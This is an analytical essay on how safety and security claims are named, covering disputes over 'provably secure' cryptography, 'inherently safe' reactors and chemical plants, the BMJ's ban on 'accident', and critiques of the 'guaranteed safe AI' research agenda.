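Cryptographers call a system "provably secure" when they have proved a certain kind of theorem about it, and they have argued over this phrase much as computer scientists argued over "verified". Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 attack on program proofs, pointed out in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) that provably secure systems "can and have been broken". Unlike the proof of the VIPER chip, which was unfinished, the proofs for these broken systems were often complete and correct.

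### The parts of a security proof

According to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), people before 1982 trusted a cryptographic scheme mainly because clever people had tried to break it and failed. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then defined what an encryption scheme should achieve and proved that their scheme achieved it, provided a certain computing problem is hard.

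Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide such a proof into four parts. Suppose a bank wants to be sure that payment orders really come from its customers. Each customer shares a secret key with the bank and uses it to compute a short tag for every order, which the bank recomputes and compares. One standard way to compute the tag, called CBC-MAC, uses an ordinary cipher such as AES. Its proof has these parts:

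1. The protocol description gives the exact steps for computing and checking tags. It requires all messages to have the same length, because the method isn't secure otherwise.
2. The definition of the adversary covers what attackers can do and what counts as success. Here they can obtain correct tags for many messages of their choice, and they succeed if they produce a correct tag for a new one.
3. The assumption is that AES output looks random to anyone without the key.
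4. The reduction is a recipe for turning any successful attack on the tags into an attack on AES.

The reduction lets a proof cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes it as a wrapper, extra code that would turn any program that breaks the protocol into one that breaks the underlying cipher. Anyone who believes the cipher is unbreakable must therefore believe the same of the protocol.

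The result can be very precise. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) gives the example of an attacker who sees tags for a billion one-kilobyte messages. The attacker's chance of forging a tag is at most 2⁻⁵⁵ (about one in 36 quadrillion) higher than the chance of breaking AES.

This is a conditional guarantee like those in program verification, but it also assumes that AES is strong, which has not been proved. Koblitz and Menezes add that a fifth step should ideally be to tell the people who will use the system exactly what the theorem establishes. Much of the dispute is about how badly cryptographers do this.

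### "Proof" or "argument"

In 2004, Neal Koblitz, a number theorist and one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began criticising security proofs. They objected to two connotations of the word "proof". The word suggests complete certainty, so people outside a specialty accept a proved theorem without question. It also suggests a long technical text that only a few experts could follow, so nobody else expects to have to read it. They preferred "argument", because people expect to be able to follow an argument and don't assume it settles the matter.

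De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had complained that nobody reads program proofs. Koblitz and Menezes went further, suggesting that the word "proof" discourages people from reading them and may stop people from studying a system's security at all. Their evidence is a long list of "provably secure" systems that other researchers later broke, but they offered no survey or experiment.

One of their cases concerns TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that a common way of combining encryption and authentication in TLS was secure, and assured users that current implementations were "safe". The proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later, four researchers showed that attackers could send altered messages and learn, perhaps from the response time, whether the recipient had rejected them for bad padding or a bad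 authentication tag. This was enough to work out parts of the original message.

In 2011 another team proved a revised version of TLS secure but warned that the result might not hold if an attacker could learn why the recipient had rejected a message. In 2013 Paterson, a member of that team, helped publish an attack in which a tiny difference in timing revealed the reason. Neither attack contradicted the theorem before it, but the 2011 paper had identified the danger, whereas the 2001 abstract had told readers there was none. Both papers offered proofs of security, so the word "proof" doesn't explain the difference. A sentence about the conditions helped, just as explanations reduced misunderstanding in the drug experiment.

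Koblitz and Menezes also object to the word "guarantee". Chris Peikert had written that certain reductions give a "hard-and-fast guarantee" that a cryptosystem is at least as hard to break as the hardest cases of some mathematical problem. Koblitz, Menezes and their colleagues put realistic numbers into one of the main theorems behind this claim. They found that if someone could solve the problem underlying the cryptosystem in time T, the theorem would give a way to solve the hard mathematical problem in time 2⁵⁰⁴ × T.

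The factor 2⁵⁰⁴ has 152 digits, and no computer could run for that long. A fast attack on the cryptosystem would therefore not contradict what anyone believes about the hard problem. The cryptosystem may still be secure, but with those numbers the theorem gives no practical reason to think so.

### Goldreich's defence of proofs and objection to "provable"

The *Journal of Cryptology* published Koblitz and Menezes' first critique in 2007. The paper contained no theorems, although the journal normally published technical results. In an *Editor's Note* (2007), Ueli Maurer acknowledged that the paper was controversial and that some cryptographers thought it unsuitable for the journal. He created a category of "position papers" for it and wrote that future ones must clearly separate opinions from technical statements and not be offensive.

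Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, had already replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He called the critics' claims "utterly wrong" and argued that cryptography needs rigorous proof more than other fields do. Attackers look for whatever the designer failed to expect, so a designer can't rely on intuition or on defences against known attacks. A good proof assumes nothing about the attackers' strategy, only that their computing power is limited.

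When someone breaks a proved system, Goldreich would usually blame the definition of security. Suppose a definition requires only that attackers can't recover the whole message. A scheme that encrypts only the second half of each message could meet this definition, and the proof would be correct. The remedy is a better definition, and giving up proofs would not help.

Yet Goldreich also called the term "provable security" "quite odd and rather inappropriate". The reasoning is that scientists should present any claim they haven't established as a conjecture. Once they have established that a system is secure under a stated definition, "provable" adds nothing. It may even cause confusion by implying that it is acceptable to call a system secure without being able to show it.

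*On the term "provable security"* (Goldreich, 2006) recounts an anecdote about a correspondent whose journal had changed "provably secure" to "probably secure". Goldreich sided with the editors. He argued that any true technical claim is either proved or a conjecture, and that authors don't need to mention a proof, so the editors had sensibly assumed that the author meant a conjecture.

This argument holds for researchers who all follow the same rule. But companies often call products "secure" without any proof, so a buyer learns something new from the word "provably". Bellare noticed in 1999 that standards bodies and software developers were starting to treat provable security as a feature of a scheme. An adjective can also influence people without informing them, as "promising" did in the drug experiment.

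Koblitz and Menezes would have been happy to drop the term "provable security" because they thought it claimed too much, and Goldreich because he thought it added nothing to the claim. A new name would not have ended their dispute, because Goldreich regarded terminology as a side issue and cared about whether cryptographers should insist on rigorous proof.

The argument became angrier after *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (Koblitz, 2007) took it to the wider readership of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Koblitz's web page lists phrases from the replies, including "petulant" and "snobbery at its purest". In *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the article a rant, but did not dispute that cryptographers used the phrase "provable security" far too often.

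Boaz Barak replied in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* that security proofs are no more "over-hyped" than proofs in calculus. With any theorem, a reader should ask what exactly it states, whether there is reason to believe its assumptions, and whether the proof is correct. This is good advice, but a reader who thinks "proof" means certainty is unlikely to ask these questions. Barak also accepted that cryptography differs from most mathematics. Whether someone can trisect an angle also depends on the precise rules, but people rely on security proofs to protect things like credit cards.

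### What the Bluetooth proof left out

Bluetooth connects devices such as phones and headsets by radio. When two devices pair, they have to agree on a secret key even though anyone nearby can intercept their messages. In the mode that Koblitz and Menezes describe, each device picks a secret number and uses it to calculate a point on an agreed curve. The devices exchange points, and each multiplies the one it receives by its own secret number. Both get the same result, and its x-coordinate becomes the key.

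An intruder could swap the points on the way. To prevent this, each device calculates a six-digit code from the exchanged points and some random numbers, and the owner confirms that the two codes match.

In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this mode. It treated each point as a single abstract object, so in the proof, altering any part of a point would almost certainly change the code. But a point has both an x- and a y-coordinate, and real devices calculated the code from the x-coordinates alone.

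Biham and Neumann (2019), in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, describe an attack they had first presented the year before. The intruder leaves both x-coordinates alone and changes both y-coordinates to zero, so the codes still match. Adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the curve's equivalent of zero, so multiplying it by any even number gives zero, while multiplying it by an odd number gives the point back. Each secret number has a one-in-two chance of being even, so both are even in a quarter of pairings. In those pairings, both devices use a key of zero, which the intruder knows.

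The simpler version of the attack works a quarter of the time, and a version in which the intruder also interferes later in the pairing works half the time. Bluetooth's designers had aimed to limit an intruder's chance of success to one in a million.

| Part of the proof | How it stood up to the attack |
|---|---|
| Protocol description | It failed, because the code depended on whole points in the proof but only on x-coordinates in real devices |
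| Definition of the adversary | It covered an intruder who alters messages on the way |
| Assumptions | The attack does not contradict them, because the intruder never has to solve the hard mathematical problem |
| Reduction | The attack reveals no error in it, since the protocol as described would have detected the altered points with near certainty |

In *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, Fischlin and Sanina confirm this mismatch and identify others. For example, the Bluetooth standard lets devices reuse their secret numbers, but Lindell's proof assumed new ones for each pairing. Most proofs also covered one pairing mode at a time, but some attacks trick two devices into using different modes.

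The devices could have stopped the attack by checking that each point they received was on the agreed curve. According to Biham and Neumann, the standard said only that a device "should" protect its secret number from invalid points, and offered this check as one of three ways to do so. Most manufacturers chose to replace the secret numbers regularly instead, which doesn't stop this attack. Manufacturers have since patched their products, and the standard has changed.

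The word "proof" can't have caused the flaw, because Lindell was analysing a protocol that already existed, but it may have delayed the discovery by making other researchers less inclined to look for problems. Nine years is a long time for such a simple attack to go unnoticed in such a common product. But Lindell had pointed out that flaws in unproved protocols of this kind had also sometimes stayed hidden for many years, and one case with no comparison can't show whether the word made any difference.

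Calling the result an "argument", as Koblitz and Menezes would prefer, might have encouraged more people to check it, but would not have shown them where to look. The most misleading word was arguably "Bluetooth", since the theorem was about a simplified protocol that no device used. Similarly, readers who see a name like "guaranteed safe AI" may ask how strong the guarantee is and forget to ask whether it covers the AI system they will use.

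### Benefits that the critics accept

Koblitz and Menezes say they oppose the hype around proofs, not proofs themselves. They accept that writing a proof forces cryptographers to be precise and complete. A proof can also rule out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. If a cryptographer can't complete a reduction, the obstacle may point to a real weakness in the design. They add that proofs also help attackers by showing them which methods not to waste time on.

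The history of a method called OAEP supports both sides. In the late 1990s, Daniel Bleichenbacher discovered an attack on an RSA encryption standard that web browsers used widely. Bellare writes that the company behind the standard switched to OAEP because he and Rogaway, who designed OAEP, had proved that it resists attacks of this type. The proof protected users against an attack that the two designers had not foreseen, as Goldreich would expect. In 2001, however, James Manger broke a version of OAEP by using information such as error messages and response times, which the proof's definition of the adversary did not cover.

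The OAEP proof also treats a hash function, a standard component, as if it were perfectly random. Goldreich, the strongest defender of proofs, considered this idealisation a useful check on a design but wanted cryptographers to abandon it, because many people mistook a result that depended on it for real security.

In another case, the two sides drew opposite lessons from the same facts. Krawczyk proposed a faster variant of a key-agreement protocol and left out a check that his proof did not seem to need. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack. The proof had errors, and some versions of the protocol were open to that attack. Koblitz and Menezes saw this as a warning against removing safeguards because of a proof, much like the "Titanic effect" that De Millo and colleagues described. Barak saw it as an example of how definitions and proofs lead step by step to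 better protocols. Barak may be right about the long run, but the proof would have left anyone who installed an insecure version worse off.

### Replacement names and their limited success

Bellare called the term "provable security" misleading in some ways five years before Koblitz and Menezes did. The central step is usually the definition, which involves no proof. Cryptographers then reduce the scheme's security to that of a component, rather than proving that the scheme is secure. Bellare therefore sometimes used "reductionist security", which describes the method without implying a guarantee. Most outsiders would not understand this name, so it would probably create few false expectations but also attract little interest.

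Bellare and Rogaway called their approach "practice-oriented provable security". "Practice-oriented" refers to their use of ordinary ciphers and exact numbers, whereas earlier theorists had often studied inefficient schemes and proved only that attacks become impractical as keys grow longer. The term was not meant to weaken the claim, and an outsider might even find the longer name more reassuring, since it could suggest that the proof holds in practice.

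In *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, Wigderson rejected Koblitz's name for the field and used "Foundations of Cryptography", which he called the standard one. That name works for a research field but can't describe a product. Goldreich's solution of calling a proved system simply "secure" would work for a product, but could make the problem worse. Specialists would know that the claim depends on a definition and some assumptions, but other readers would see an unqualified promise of safety, with no hint of mathematics that might lead them to ask about conditions.

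None of these names replaced "provable security". Rogaway estimated in 2004 that about half the papers at the main cryptography conferences followed the approach. In 2016 he gave a similar figure for academic work in the field and still used the term in his title. Both figures are one founder's rough estimates of how popular the method was, and they don't measure use of the phrase. But Koblitz and Menezes, who had good reason to notice a change, wrote in 2019 that the terms were "firmly established". They were still asking cryptographers to delete them, and kept that request when they updated the paper in 2021. "Reductionist" survived as a technical adjective, which both critics use.

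One likely reason is that the name was useful to the people who used it. Bellare reported that some users had begun to prefer schemes with provable security, so a designer who switched to "reductionist security" might have lost those users to a competitor. Cryptographers also knew what the term meant, and the people it might mislead had no say in the choice.

Some researchers have instead included the conditions in the claim. Fischlin and Sanina concluded that nobody could prove the full Bluetooth system secure in the usual sense, because known attacks break it. They proved a weaker result, called "trust on first use", in which later connections are secure if no attacker interfered with the first one. The phrase is almost as short as "provably secure", and the owner of a new headset can learn from it to be careful during the first connection.

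## Disputes over words in safety engineering

Engineers who deal with physical hazards have also argued over words such as "safe" and "accident", and some of them now object to how AI researchers use "safety". Nuclear experts tried to restrict a misleading term, chemical engineers chose a comparative term over an absolute one, a US government department asked for an official definition, and a medical journal banned a word. These cases give some idea of what might happen if AI researchers tried to change or restrict a name like "guaranteed safe AI".

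### "Inherently safe" reactors

By the early 1980s, the growth of nuclear power in the United States had stopped. In *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984), a group that included the physicist Alvin Weinberg considered how it might revive. In a 1985 article with the same main title, the group blamed the halt on slow growth in demand for electricity, high costs, and public fear of radiation. They judged that existing reactors posed a very low and falling risk to the public but still recommended developing "inherently safe reactors", perhaps because they wanted a design that people would trust as well as one with a lower estimated risk.

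One of their two examples was a Swedish design called PIUS, short for "Process Inherent Ultimate Safety". Its core sits in a large pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. While the pumps run normally, a balance of pressures keeps the pool water out of the core. If the pumps fail, the balance is lost and the water flows in without anyone opening a valve.

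Supporters of new reactors presented them as different in kind from existing ones. One wrote in The New Republic (*Safe Nuclear Power and the Coalition Against It*) that the difference was "qualitative and easily grasped". Opponents mocked the phrase "inherently safe". The subtitle of *The Nuclear Power Deception* (Makhijani and Saleska, 1996) lists "inherently safe" reactors as nuclear mythology, along with the famous 1950s promise of electricity "too cheap to meter".

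The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had by then tried to settle what the term meant. An engineer from ABB Atom, the company developing PIUS, chaired an IAEA meeting on safety vocabulary in Sweden in 1988, which led to the agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The report required each technical definition to fit the public's common-sense understanding of the term, partly in the hope of making the industry more credible.

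They therefore read "inherently safe" literally and treated inherent safety as "equivalent to absolute safety". By this definition, a plant is inherently safe only if its designers have removed its hazards altogether, so that no failure can bring them back. A reactor contains several hazards, including radioactive material that keeps producing heat after shutdown, possible power surges, and high temperatures and pressures. They wrote that removing all of these "appears to be impossible" at practical sizes, and concluded that "the unqualified use of 'inherently safe' should be avoided" for a whole plant or its reactor.

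They did allow the term for a single named hazard. A plant with no combustible materials, for example, is inherently safe against fire. They treated several related terms in the same way:

| Term | Meaning in the 1991 guidance | Possible misunderstanding | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe | The design has eliminated a hazard | The whole plant is free of hazards | Name the hazard |
| Passive | A component or system works with little or no outside power or control | It cannot fail | Do not treat "passive" as meaning "reliable" |
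| Walkaway safe | The plant stays safe for some time without action by its staff | The staff may leave after an incident | State the length of the "grace period" instead |
| Fault-tolerant | One design copes better with faults than another | The design copes with any fault | Use the term only to compare two designs |

The guidance gives a shutdown system much like the one in PIUS as an example of passive safety, not inherent safety. The distinction matters because passive equipment can still break or be sabotaged. ABB Atom had a maker's knowledge of PIUS but had still put "inherent" and "ultimate" in the reactor's name. The dispute therefore doesn't simply fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, which might suggest that cautious makers were correcting overconfident backers.

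The paper also proposes a "sanity test" for definitions of "inherently safe". A definition fails if it would have let people apply the term to Three Mile Island or Chernobyl using only what they knew before the accidents. "Guaranteed safe AI" would fail a similar test. If a DNA-screening system had a quantitative guarantee based on a world model with an unnoticed fault, it would count as "guaranteed safe" until it let a dangerous order through. "Verified" and any other conditional term would also fail, so the test doesn't show that conditional guarantees are worthless. But it is a good reason not to describe them with a word that most people understand as absolute.

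The IAEA's advice did not end the use of the phrase. Weinberg (2003), in *New Life for Nuclear Power*, still expected "inherently safe nuclear energy technologies" to evolve. In 2023, 32 years after the first guidance, the IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* repeated the advice and discouraged further terms, including "catastrophe free" and "walk away safe". It added that using such a term for one design could suggest that other designs are not safe enough. The name "guaranteed safe AI" could similarly suggest that other safety agendas do not make AI safe enough.

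The modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactor was the other design that Weinberg's group recommended, and China has since completed one. The 2023 document describes the aim behind such reactors as "passively safe", not "inherently safe", so the agency seems to have followed its own advice. However, the document also says that microreactors, which are small enough to build in a factory, "self-adjust in all operational conditions" and use passive systems to prevent the core from melting. A reader could find this just as reassuring as "inherently safe", so avoiding the phrase doesn't necessarily make a claim more modest.

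### "Inherently safer" chemical plants

Much of the thinking in the 1991 nuclear guidance came from Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who argued that designers should remove hazards where they can, instead of adding equipment to guard against them. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers similarly says that safety is "built into the process or product, not added on" (AIChE).

Suppose a water treatment plant disinfects with chlorine, a poisonous gas, and keeps 30 tonnes of it in a tank. A conventional safety engineer might add alarms and a stronger tank. An engineer following Kletz would first ask whether the plant could use bleach instead, or keep only one tonne of chlorine. Either change would make the plant safer but not safe, because bleach can injure people and a tonne of chlorine can kill them.

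Kletz's 1985 guide had "Inherently Safer and Simpler Plants" in its subtitle. Engineers can defend the claim that a plant is "safer" even if it later has an accident. The word also leads readers to ask what the plant is safer than, which "safe" does not. Chemical engineers still use the term more than 30 years later, as in *Guidelines for Inherently Safer Chemical Processes* (2019), a manual from the industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public expects less of an "inherently safer" plant than of an "inherently safe" one.

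The word caused more difficulty when American politicians wanted to use the principle against terrorism. A plant that holds a smaller amount of poisonous gas is a less attractive target, so some lawmakers wanted to require companies to consider safer designs. At a 2006 hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, the chairman, James Inhofe, asked what relation "inherently safer technology" had, "if any", to security against attacks. Hendershot (2006), a chemical engineer, told the committee that inherently safer design was a philosophy, "not a specific technology or set of tools".

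A philosophy is hard to turn into a rule that an inspector can enforce. If the waterworks cuts its store of chlorine from 30 tonnes to one, it will need 30 small deliveries in place of each large one. People living beside the plant would be safer, but people along the railway might not be. The law would have to specify whose risk counts, which existing design to compare with the new one, and how much improvement is enough at what cost. Engineers can weigh these questions for each plant, but a statute has to answer them in general. A report quoted in Chemical Processing's *How Should Industry Tackle Threats?* criticized federal security standards for leaving out transport hazards, such as unguarded railcars.

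Opponents of a mandate for inherently safer technology (IST) could also point out that the term had no agreed definition. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Formal Definition of IST* (2010), people complained in every political discussion of IST that nobody had clearly defined it or explained how to measure it. The Department of Homeland Security asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety for a technical definition in 2009 and had one by 2010.

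The group that wrote the definition warned that it would not settle the political debate. They had condensed "a very complex technical philosophy" into a short statement for people without technical training. Chemical Facility Security News' *IST Definition* (2010) agreed that it would give neither side political cover. Lawmakers now had a statement of the principle, but still no simple way to tell whether a particular plant had done enough to follow it.

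Industry opposition was another obstacle, besides the lack of a definition. Legal Planet's *Chemical Policy and Homeland Security Redux* (2009) reported that Congress had dropped similar provisions from an earlier bill after "vigorous industry objections". Companies had a financial reason to oppose such a law whatever its wording, so the vague term may have given them a convenient argument without changing the outcome.

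Legislators have had more success requiring plants to consider inherently safer technology than requiring them to adopt it. The House draft of 2009 would have required major plants only to evaluate the approach. By 2019, according to CCPS, New Jersey and several other American jurisdictions required certain plants to consider it. Legal Planet's *And Now for Something Completely Different* (2014) describes how, after a 2013 explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, a federal working group considered adding inherently safer technology to existing safety programmes. A legislator could similarly require AI developers to explain why they had or hadn't used a formal guarantee, without having to define "guaranteed safe" in law.

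### "Accident" and "crash"

Some people have proposed calling certain AI failures "AI accidents", but critics of the word "accident" have objected that it seems to excuse harm. In June 2001 the *BMJ*, a leading British medical journal, banned inappropriate use of the word. In the editorial that announced the ban, *Accidents are not unpredictable*, Ronald Davis and Barry Pless argued that people often take an accident to be a chance event or an act of God, and therefore unavoidable. They wrote that most injuries are predictable and preventable, and they preferred "crash", which describes what happened without suggesting why.

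Editors could make exceptions to the ban, and authors could keep "accident" where it was part of an official disease classification. The journal also had trouble finding a general replacement, since "crash" doesn't cover a fall or an overdose. Davis and Pless half-seriously suggested inventing the word "injident".

*Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001) reported many complaints from readers about political correctness. The ban was also hard to enforce. In *An accident?*, a reader's comment, Bruggen regretted finding "accident" used repeatedly in a later *BMJ* editorial. But the campaign has spread beyond medicine. California's transport department recommends "crash" in a leaflet that still gives the journal's main reasons (Caltrans, 2025), which suggests it thinks people still need persuading.

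Surveys support only part of the *BMJ*'s reasoning. In a telephone survey of 943 American adults, about 71% thought that accidents were unpredictable, as Davis and Pless feared, but 83% associated the word with preventability (Girasek, *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, 1999). A later review of eleven studies from seven countries found that between 56% and 89% of people thought the events were preventable, even when the researchers had called them accidents (Girasek, *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?*). People evidently don't draw every conclusion from a word that experts expect. A campaign against "guaranteed" could make the same mistake if it assumed, without asking readers, that they take the word to mean zero risk.

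Tara Goddard and colleagues (2019) tested how the wording of news reports affects blame. They had earlier reviewed 200 American articles about drivers hitting pedestrians or cyclists, and found that reporters often wrote "accident" and made the victim the subject of the sentence (Hannigan, 2021, in *Research*). For the experiment, 999 people each read one of three versions of a story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023) reprints all three:

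1. The ordinary version reported an "accident" in which a car struck a man "wearing dark clothing".
2. The driver-focused version reported a "crash" in which a driver struck the man, and left out the clothing.
3. The version with context kept the driver-focused wording and added that this was the city's eighth pedestrian death that year, on a street with fast traffic and too few lights.

The driver-focused version reduced blame on the pedestrian by 30% and, according to *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (Nira, 2020), increased blame on the driver. The version with context shifted blame towards the road and increased support for pavements, crossings and lower speed limits.

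The 30% is not strictly a label effect, because the facts changed too. Dark clothing makes a pedestrian harder to see, so readers who learned about it had some reason to blame the man more. The first two versions also differed in several words and in the subject of each sentence, so the experiment can't show how much, if anything, replacing "accident" with "crash" contributed.

*Language Matters* (von Schneidemesser and Caviola, 2025), a German replication, came closer to holding the facts constant. Its 1,537 participants each read one of three similar reports. None of the reports mentioned clothing, and the first two gave almost the same facts.

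| Readers' answers | Ordinary wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording plus context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blame for the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Share of blame for the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Share of blame for other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would take away the driver's licence if a court found the driver responsible | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
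| Support safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Changing the wording moved 4.5 points of blame away from the pedestrian, about 9% of the original share. The American figure of 30% was much higher, but the articles and countries differed considerably, so the missing clothing is not the only possible explanation. Adding context moved another 11.2 points. That version also left out a claim that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian, and removing this excuse caused some of the change.

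Again, opinions changed more than support for action. There were no statistically significant differences in support for safer street design or in answers to a separate question about rebuilding a street. Support for more police checks rose significantly, from 65.4% with ordinary wording to 70.9% with context, but the new wording alone made no significant difference. The survey asked every group who was responsible for the "accident", which could have weakened any effect of replacing that word in the article.

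Like the drug trial, these results suggest that stating the conditions of a guarantee could matter more than choosing a milder word. The evidence is indirect, because assigning blame for a death is a different judgement from having confidence in a research programme.

### Which remedies worked

Each remedy would change the name "guaranteed safe AI" differently:

| Remedy | Possible result for the DNA-screening project | Main weakness in the earlier case |
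|---|---|---|
| Use a comparative | "Safer DNA screening by design" | Lawmakers still had to decide how much safer was enough |
| Name the hazard | "Screening with a guaranteed limit on approvals of known toxins" | People continued to use the short, unqualified phrase |
| Write an official definition | "Guaranteed safe AI", with a definition from a standards body | The definition did not settle the dispute over what the law should require |
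| Ban the word | Journals reject "guaranteed" in titles | The word kept appearing, and readers resented the ban |

The comparative "safer" has the best record, but it was also the easiest to introduce. Kletz built it into the principle, so chemical engineers didn't have to give up an existing name, whereas the IAEA and the *BMJ* were trying to change established habits. An AI agenda without a well-known name could easily follow Kletz, but this would be harder for "guaranteed safe AI", which already appears in papers and funding programmes.

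Naming the hazard in a title would give a funder more information than a comparative such as "safer", because it shows what the guarantee leaves out. A screening system with a guaranteed limit for known toxins might still approve a new one, and the longer title would make this fairly obvious. But a longer title is also easier to shorten, and an official could cut it back to "guaranteed screening" in a single briefing, just as people continued to write "inherently safe" without naming a hazard.

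An official definition works best for people who have to read it, such as suppliers bidding for a contract. The British defence standard that distinguished a "formal proof" from a "rigorous argument" had such readers. The American definition of inherently safer technology had to serve politicians who disagreed about whether companies should pay for safer plants, and no definition could have resolved that disagreement.

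Researchers may worry that a modest name will attract less support. Kletz's experience is somewhat reassuring, since a 1991 IAEA publication reported that the chemical industry was widely accepting these ideas. But the full title of the 1985 guide began with "Cheaper, Safer Plants", so Kletz was also offering companies a way to save money.

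## Reactions to "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" AI

Advocates of mathematical assurance for AI have used three main names for their goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in the 2010s of "provably beneficial" AI, meaning machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. In September 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed "provably safe systems", which they called "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's subtitle. In May 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that included Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, introduced "guaranteed safe AI".

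Replacing "beneficial" with "safe" narrowed the promise, since a machine can avoid harm without doing any good. Replacing "provably" with "guaranteed" let in methods that fall short of proof, but few readers would notice, because "guaranteed" sounds just as firm. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) treats provably safe AI as one strategy within the broader family of guaranteed safe AI.

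The 2024 paper also lists several older agendas as central examples, some with more cautious names. Jeannette Wing had written about "trustworthy" AI, and Yoshua Bengio about a "cautious scientist" AI. Both signed the paper, so they evidently accepted the new name, although it is much more confident than Bengio's.

### What the guarantee would consist of

In the proposed design, a powerful AI submits a plan or a piece of code for the verifier to check and never acts on the world directly. A plan goes ahead if it passes; otherwise, the system blocks it or hands control to a simpler backup.

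Nora Ammann, a co-author who answered the paper's critics in early 2025, described a version with two controllers. For example, an advanced AI might run an electricity grid with a simple, well-understood program as backup. The verifier would only have to prove that the simple program could still bring the grid back to a safe state a couple of steps from now, not that the AI will always run the grid safely. If that proof fails, the simple program takes over.

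The paper defines "guaranteed safe" more loosely than the term suggests. The guarantee has to be quantitative, and the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. A "guaranteed safe" system can therefore have a known chance of causing harm, if people have accepted that risk.

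The paper also grades the components by rigour. A level 0 verifier, the lowest grade, gives no quantitative guarantee. The table shows what a team building the DNA-screening system could claim with a level 0 verifier and with each of the three main kinds of guarantee in the definition.

| Assurance | What the team could say |
|---|---|
| None (level 0) | "We tested the system and were satisfied with the results" |
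| A converging estimate | "We estimate that the risk is below one in a million, and more computing would bring us closer to a true limit" |
| A sound bound | "The risk is at most one in a million if the world model is right" |
| A formal proof | "The system will meet its specification for every order if the world model is right" |

Level 0 doesn't meet the paper's definition of "guaranteed safe", but the other three levels do. A funder who reads only the name can't tell which of those three they would be funding.

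One of the paper's own examples, bridge engineering, suggests a more modest reading of "guaranteed", because people don't usually call bridges "guaranteed safe" even though they have become much safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of engineering then brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This more than sixtyfold improvement is a good argument for theory over trial and error.

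### Two critics

Andrew Dickson responded to both papers in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021 after NASA engineers used a verification tool to check that internal bugs would not make its software fail. But by one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk on a Mars mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so if software caused 20% of those failures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

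Dickson thought the threats from AI would be much harder to model than a landing. Precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data would be just as hard to get. A scan of a millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

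The essay also argued that a buyer could not tell whether a machine was the one described in the proof, and that AI would not help enough in time. Dickson expected AI to be useful for writing proofs but saw little sign that it would soon build the models. AI has since proved famous open problems, which supports the expectation about proofs. Those proofs did not need a model of a human body, so they do not resolve the doubt about models.

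In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made three objections. First, even a small modern AI model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Second, even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Third, software that AI writes and verifies will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so developers will keep building general AI and its risks will remain. A verified "tool" AI is also easy to turn into an agent, since anyone can repeatedly ask it what to do next and connect the answers to a robot.

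Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a program-testing library with around a million users, said of formal verification, "I quite like it," but objected to papers that "substantially over-claim". The talk's title is much harsher than these remarks. Omohundro responded to the talk by insisting that formal methods are underrated, although both want them to play a part in AI safety. Omohundro may have been responding partly to the talk's title, and Hatfield-Dodds may have been responding partly to the agenda's name.

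### Sorting the objections

The table sorts the main objections by whether they target the agenda's name, its content, or the content as the name suggests it.

| Objection | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Guaranteed" does not suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several | The name | The critic works on the agenda and accepts the plan |
| Large neural networks are too big to verify | The content as the name suggests it | The plan is to check what the AI proposes, not the network |
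| Nobody can guarantee a failure rate of 0% in the physical world | The content as the name suggests it | The 2024 paper accepts a limit on risk |
| Nobody can model the world well enough | The content | It applies equally to "AI with conditional quantitative safety bounds" |
| A buyer can't tell whether the proof describes this machine | The content | Any certificate for a physical product faces the same difficulty |
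| Verified tools will not replace general AI | The content | It concerns what developers will choose to build |
| Advocates claim strong guarantees when they argue that the work matters, and narrow uses when they argue that it is feasible | Partly the content, partly what the name suggests | The name mentions no limit on where the guarantee applies |

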